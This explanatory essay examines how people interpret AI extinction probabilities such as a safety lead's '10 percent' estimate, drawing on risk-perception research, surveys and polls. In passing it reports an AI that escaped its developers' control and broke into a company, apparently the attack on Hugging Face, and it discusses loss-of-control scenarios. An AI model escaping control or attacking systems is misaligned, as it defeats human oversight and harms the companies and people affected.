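Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who says it may mean only that they can't rule out catastrophe and wouldn't be astonished if it happened. People outside the companies heard the head of a safety team reporting a dangerous fault.

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when someone with Hubinger's job title says "10%", most non-technical people, including journalists, assume it is an expert estimate rather than a gut feeling. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain this mistake by noting that most of the probabilities people come across do rest on some method, so people tend to trust a risk more when it has a number attached.

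Other readers dismissed the number. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* ("They Are Gambling with Our Lives") claims that it means absolutely nothing and could as easily be 90 percent or zero. That goes too far, because the number at least reflects what Hubinger believes, and he plainly doesn't believe the risk is zero. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the posts but suspected that some of the messaging was marketing ahead of the companies' stock-market listings. Coxon denied that it was a stunt, and Xataka notes that he gave up his equity when he left, which is good evidence that he is sincere but doesn't show that he is right.

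Many people also missed which AI the warning was about. Someone who saw only the percentage could easily have thought it applied to the chatbot on their phone. But Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

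The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also mixes up the dates, changing Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline.

But people can understand the same odds and still react differently, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. Psychologists have studied these differences for half a century.

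### Ninety survive or ten die

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. Some read that out of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Others read the same figures as deaths, so that 10 people die during surgery and none during radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18 percent of those who read about survival, compared with 44 percent of those who read about deaths.

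"AI has a 99 percent chance of leaving everyone alive" and "AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone" also describe the same odds. If people respond as they did to the cancer treatments, more of them will accept AI after reading the first sentence than after reading the second. This is an inference, since McNeil and colleagues asked about a patient's own treatment, not the survival of humanity. Their patients also had to choose between two dangerous options, while many people think AI has a safe alternative, which is not to build it. The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI, but nobody can estimate its size from a study of lung cancer.

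Another difference is that the phrase "99 percent safe" doesn't mention death. A company that used it and a campaigner who said "1 percent chance that everyone dies" could both be honest and leave their audiences with opposite impressions.

### Why the last 1 percent counts for so much

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In one problem in *Prospect Theory* (1979), people chose between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and taking a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is the same, but 83 percent preferred the certain loss, much as people buy insurance. When the same amounts were prizes, 72 percent preferred the gamble, much as people buy lottery tickets. In both cases, most people acted as if 1 in 1,000 were a bigger chance than it is.

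People also give extra weight to certainty. Most people (80 percent) preferred a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, most people (65 percent) preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

In a 1992 paper, *Advances in Prospect Theory*, they fitted a formula to these patterns. A loss with probability p gets a weight of:

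w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

| Chance of the loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 11% | 18.0% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

By this formula, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies would feel like 4 percent, which is why "99 percent safe" sounds much worse than "safe". Cutting the risk from 1 percent to zero would lower the felt risk by four points, while cutting it from 11 percent to 10 would lower it by only one. Yet both cuts save 82 million lives in expectation. A specialist who believes the risk is 11 percent might be proud of getting it down to 10, but the public might hardly notice.

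However, Kahneman and Tversky fitted the formula to choices that 25 graduate students made between sums of money, and applying it to extinction is guesswork. They also warned that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events instead of exaggerating them. The theory therefore can't predict whether people who hear that the risk is one in a million will worry too much or not at all.

### When people stop looking at the odds

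Cass Sunstein thinks strong emotions can make people disregard probability almost entirely, which he calls probability neglect. In his 2002 article of that name, he draws on an experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the two amounts were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than 50 percent more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

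Few outcomes are more upsetting than everyone's death, so probability neglect would lead people to react to a 1 percent chance of it much as they would to a 10 percent chance, or perhaps one in a million. If safety research cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, most of their fear might remain. However, the experiment did not involve extinction. Emotion may also not be the only cause, because people find it harder to multiply a shock by a probability than to multiply $20 by one.

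Talk of extinction doesn't frighten everyone, though. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to demand regulation of AI, saw this as the main problem in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they haven't experienced. Their test shows which messages worked but can't establish why. If they are right, some people hear "1 percent" and feel doomed while others put it out of their minds, and the actual number has little influence on either group.

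Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. This might help explain the uproar of September 2026. A year earlier, an AI that escaped its developers' control was mostly something from films. By the time Coxon resigned, people had seen news reports of one breaking into a company.

### Dread

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely matched the number of people each activity or technology killed in a year. Other people's rankings also depended on how much they dreaded a risk and how unfamiliar it was. People dread risks that they can't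 control, didn't choose and that could kill many people at once. A risk seems unfamiliar if it is new or invisible, or if scientists don't understand it well.

Superintelligence has nearly all of these features, so we might expect people to fear a 1 percent risk from it more than a 1 percent risk from something familiar. About 1 in 100 Americans will die in a car accident, yet nearly everyone still gets into cars. But the comparison is limited because the experts Slovic studied could count deaths. AI specialists have no extinctions to count, so they can't claim that their judgments rest on data any more than the public's do.

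Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people calm, either. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote during the dispute that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This is only one person's account, and worried people may be more likely to take senior jobs at a company that talks about safety. Still, concern about AI isn't confined to the public.

Slovic also noticed that people treat some accidents as signals. Three Mile Island in 1979 caused few if any deaths, but it badly damaged the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that nobody had the technology under control. The attack on Hugging Face may have had a similar effect. It killed nobody, but people can reasonably treat it as evidence about how well AI companies control their systems.

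### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The 2022 persuasion tournament compared experts' forecasts with superforecasters', and its organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public. In a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the public's median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'.

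The researchers then asked the same people again, but first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn one day becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They also asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
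| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8.2 billion people alive, the first answer for all causes implies 410 million expected deaths and the second implies about 550. The researchers hadn't offered any argument about AI, and none could be expected to change people's minds by that much.

The second answers may not reflect people's real opinions any better than the first. Many people may say "2 percent" when they just mean "very unlikely", because they rarely use percentages below 1. But the second method may have pushed their answers too low. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people gave the lowest probability that was left. Karger says they may have little sense of small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

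The second answer for all causes, one in 15 million, also looks too low to be a careful estimate. It is about as low as the lowest estimate of the chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation by 2100. Most such impacts would leave some survivors, but the answer was also supposed to cover nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

Even a single method can produce more than one "public estimate". Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its earlier survey asking Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and the median was about 15 percent. A journalist could report either of these, or 2 percent, or 1 in 30 million, as what ordinary people think.

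### Are specialists immune?

Nobody had tried the second method on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee, giving a personal view, expected it to have a smaller effect on them than on the public, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the public's answers fell by a factor of more than half a million. If the experts' answers fell by a factor of 10,000, their 3 percent chance of extinction by AI would become about 1 in 330,000.

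Nobody knows which part of the new method made the difference, because the researchers changed the examples and the answer format at the same time. Two readers discussed an experiment that would separate the two effects. Some people would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning, and others would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. Running the experiment on specialists too would be worth the effort, given how often people cite their numbers.

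Training doesn't protect people from other effects of this kind. McNeil and colleagues included 424 doctors in their cancer study, and the wording influenced them about as much as it influenced patients. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who deal with such questions at work, whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, 21 percent refused. When they read the same risk as 20 out of every 100 such patients, 41 percent refused.

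Karger recalls that Lina Khan, while head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked if she thought there was no chance of extinction, she said it wasn't zero but maybe 15 percent. That is three times the median estimate of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Khan had experience regulating technology companies, but that work gives no practice in estimating unlikely events.

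Specialists are probably more consistent than the public, but that doesn't make them accurate. A researcher who always says 10 percent may have settled on that figure because colleagues say 10 or 20. Someone whose colleagues say 50 percent may even feel moderate saying 10, although this is speculation. It would be useful to know what figure the same researcher would have given after seeing a list of one-in-a-million events.

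### What the polls show

Americans were worried about AI before September 2026. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that half of them thought it very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. In a poll of 3,008 voters that ended three months before Coxon resigned, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left it out.

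It's hard to believe that a quarter of voters expect humanity to die out yet care more about two other things. Some may think extinction will happen long after their own deaths, or that no politician could stop it. Others may have chosen "likely" to express a general dislike of AI, since their answer to a poll has no consequences for them.

Polls taken after the uproar found widespread concern. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports on a mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, in which 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

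These words, like Anthropic's "very low", can't be converted into percentages. The 17 percent who said "almost certainly" went well beyond Hubinger's view, unless they just picked the strongest answer available.

The uproar also seems to have changed general attitudes less than the 110 million views might suggest. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 39 percent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. A three-point change in a poll that size could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March.

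### An hour with a worried expert

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people's estimates changed after they heard a specialist's case in person. At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gave a short talk and then answered questions for about 50 minutes. The organisers compared the answers 89 people gave before and afterwards. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

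This suggests that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views a lot but hardly changes the views of people who already know the arguments. It doesn't show that the newcomers got closer to the truth, since a persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote the study.

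The answer format may also have raised the estimates. People had to choose one of seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible" by the organisers. Somebody who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as somebody who thought it was 4 percent. The label for 20 to 40 percent was "possible but unlikely", so a person who wanted to express mild doubt could be recorded as giving a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Given the tournament survey, the Harvard one would be worth repeating with ranges that go down to one in a million.

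### How bad people think extinction is

The public and specialists may also disagree about what is at stake. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to members of the public in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. In the basic version, only about 23 percent thought the difference between 80 percent dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between nobody dying and 80 percent dying. People did think humanity should prevent extinction, but mostly because of the deaths and suffering.

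More people agreed with Parfit when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or about the extinction of an animal species instead of humans. Most people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would go on to build a utopia. In a separate sample of people who work on reducing existential risk, most agreed with Parfit without any prompting.

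So a specialist who hears "1 percent" may think of losing millions of years of future history, while someone else thinks of 8.2 billion deaths. That difference in values should make the same number alarm specialists more than the public. It often doesn't appear to, so the difference can't explain why the public reacted so strongly in September.

### Did the public misread the number?

Some specialists would say that people misread Hubinger. There is plenty of evidence that people handle small probabilities badly, most clearly from the tournament survey. News reports also left out that he was talking about future systems. On this view, the public should calm down and leave the estimates to people who understand them.

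But people understand a probability as large as 10 percent fairly well, even if they have no skill with tiny ones. It is the chance of guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number. As Axios points out, hardly anyone would board a plane or take a drug that had a 10 percent chance of killing them.

People are also entitled to ask for more safety when someone else imposes the risk. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those they don't. The multiple is rough, and later researchers questioned how he got it, but people who make this distinction aren't miscalculating the risk. A skier can reasonably object to a factory poisoning the local water, even if skiing is more dangerous.

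A specialist may have stopped asking whether the risk is acceptable because they are asking whether their own work reduces it. Suppose an engineer believes that the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent if her careful company leaves the AI race and 10 percent if it stays in. She can then believe that staying saves 164 million lives in expectation (0.02 × 8.2 billion). Coxon describes roughly this attitude at Anthropic, where people "believe no one else will act responsibly". But voters and governments can ask whether anyone should be running the race. Even if the engineer is right about her own choice, a 10 percent risk would still be intolerable.

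The policies people support in polls are also more moderate than their fears. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 47 percent favoured slowing down and 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Independent standards would be worth having at almost any level of risk. A pause, which 48 percent told Politico they wanted, would mean giving up more, so the case for it depends more on the probability of catastrophe.

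The public may well have misunderstood when the danger would come and which systems it would come from. But the public seems to be a better judge of whether a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is acceptable than specialists who have grown used to the number. The same polls are not evidence that the 10 percent is correct.

### How to state the number

Anyone who gives an estimate like Hubinger's could prevent much of this confusion by adding a few details. His posts included more of them than most of the coverage did, but left some out.

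| Detail | In Hubinger's posts | What he could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Period | "Within the next decade" | The date it ends, September 2036 |
| Event | AI kills all humans | A separate figure for permanent loss of control |
| Condition | The danger comes from superintelligence, not present models | How likely superintelligence is by then, and what he assumes governments will do |
| Source | His personal opinion | The main evidence behind it |
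| Range | More than 10 percent | An upper limit, since 90 percent is also more than 10 |
| Frequency | None | More than 10 in 100 |
| Familiar comparison | None | More likely than guessing the last digit of a phone number |

The period and the event a forecast covers can matter more than everything else in the table. In a later project that Karger describes, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and included disasters in which AI halves the population and leaves people much worse off. The worried group said 40 percent and the sceptics said 30. Someone who heard only the 0.1 percent figure would not guess that the sceptics thought AI was so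 dangerous in the long run.

Giving both a percentage and a frequency helps, because a speaker who picks only one can push the audience towards worry or calm. The clinicians in Slovic's study found "20 out of 100" more alarming than "20 percent". Words such as "very unlikely" work better with a number next to them. In experiments by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), readers of sentences from climate reports interpreted such words more as intended when the number was in the sentence than when they had to look it up in a table.

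Comparing the risk to a familiar one needs the most care. A list of very rare events can lower people's estimates, as the tournament survey showed, so the familiar risk should be about as likely as the one being explained, and the explanation should include how the two differ. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of extinction is about the same as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, but extinction would kill everyone else too.

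Even a well-stated number may not help people decide what to do. Harford describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or laptops. A p(doom) can have the same weakness if it comes without an account of how the catastrophe would happen. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists build a virus should put money into vaccines and disease monitoring, while someone who expects AI to escape human control should care more about how companies train and contain it.

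A forecaster who thinks the risk is 1 percent could put all this together by saying, "I think there is about a 1 percent chance, or 1 in 100, that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2050, most likely because we build superintelligence and lose control of it. I'm assuming governments do no more about it than they do today. This is my judgement, not a measurement, and anything from 0.1 to 5 percent seems reasonable to me. A 1 percent risk is about the same as your lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, except that everyone would die at once."
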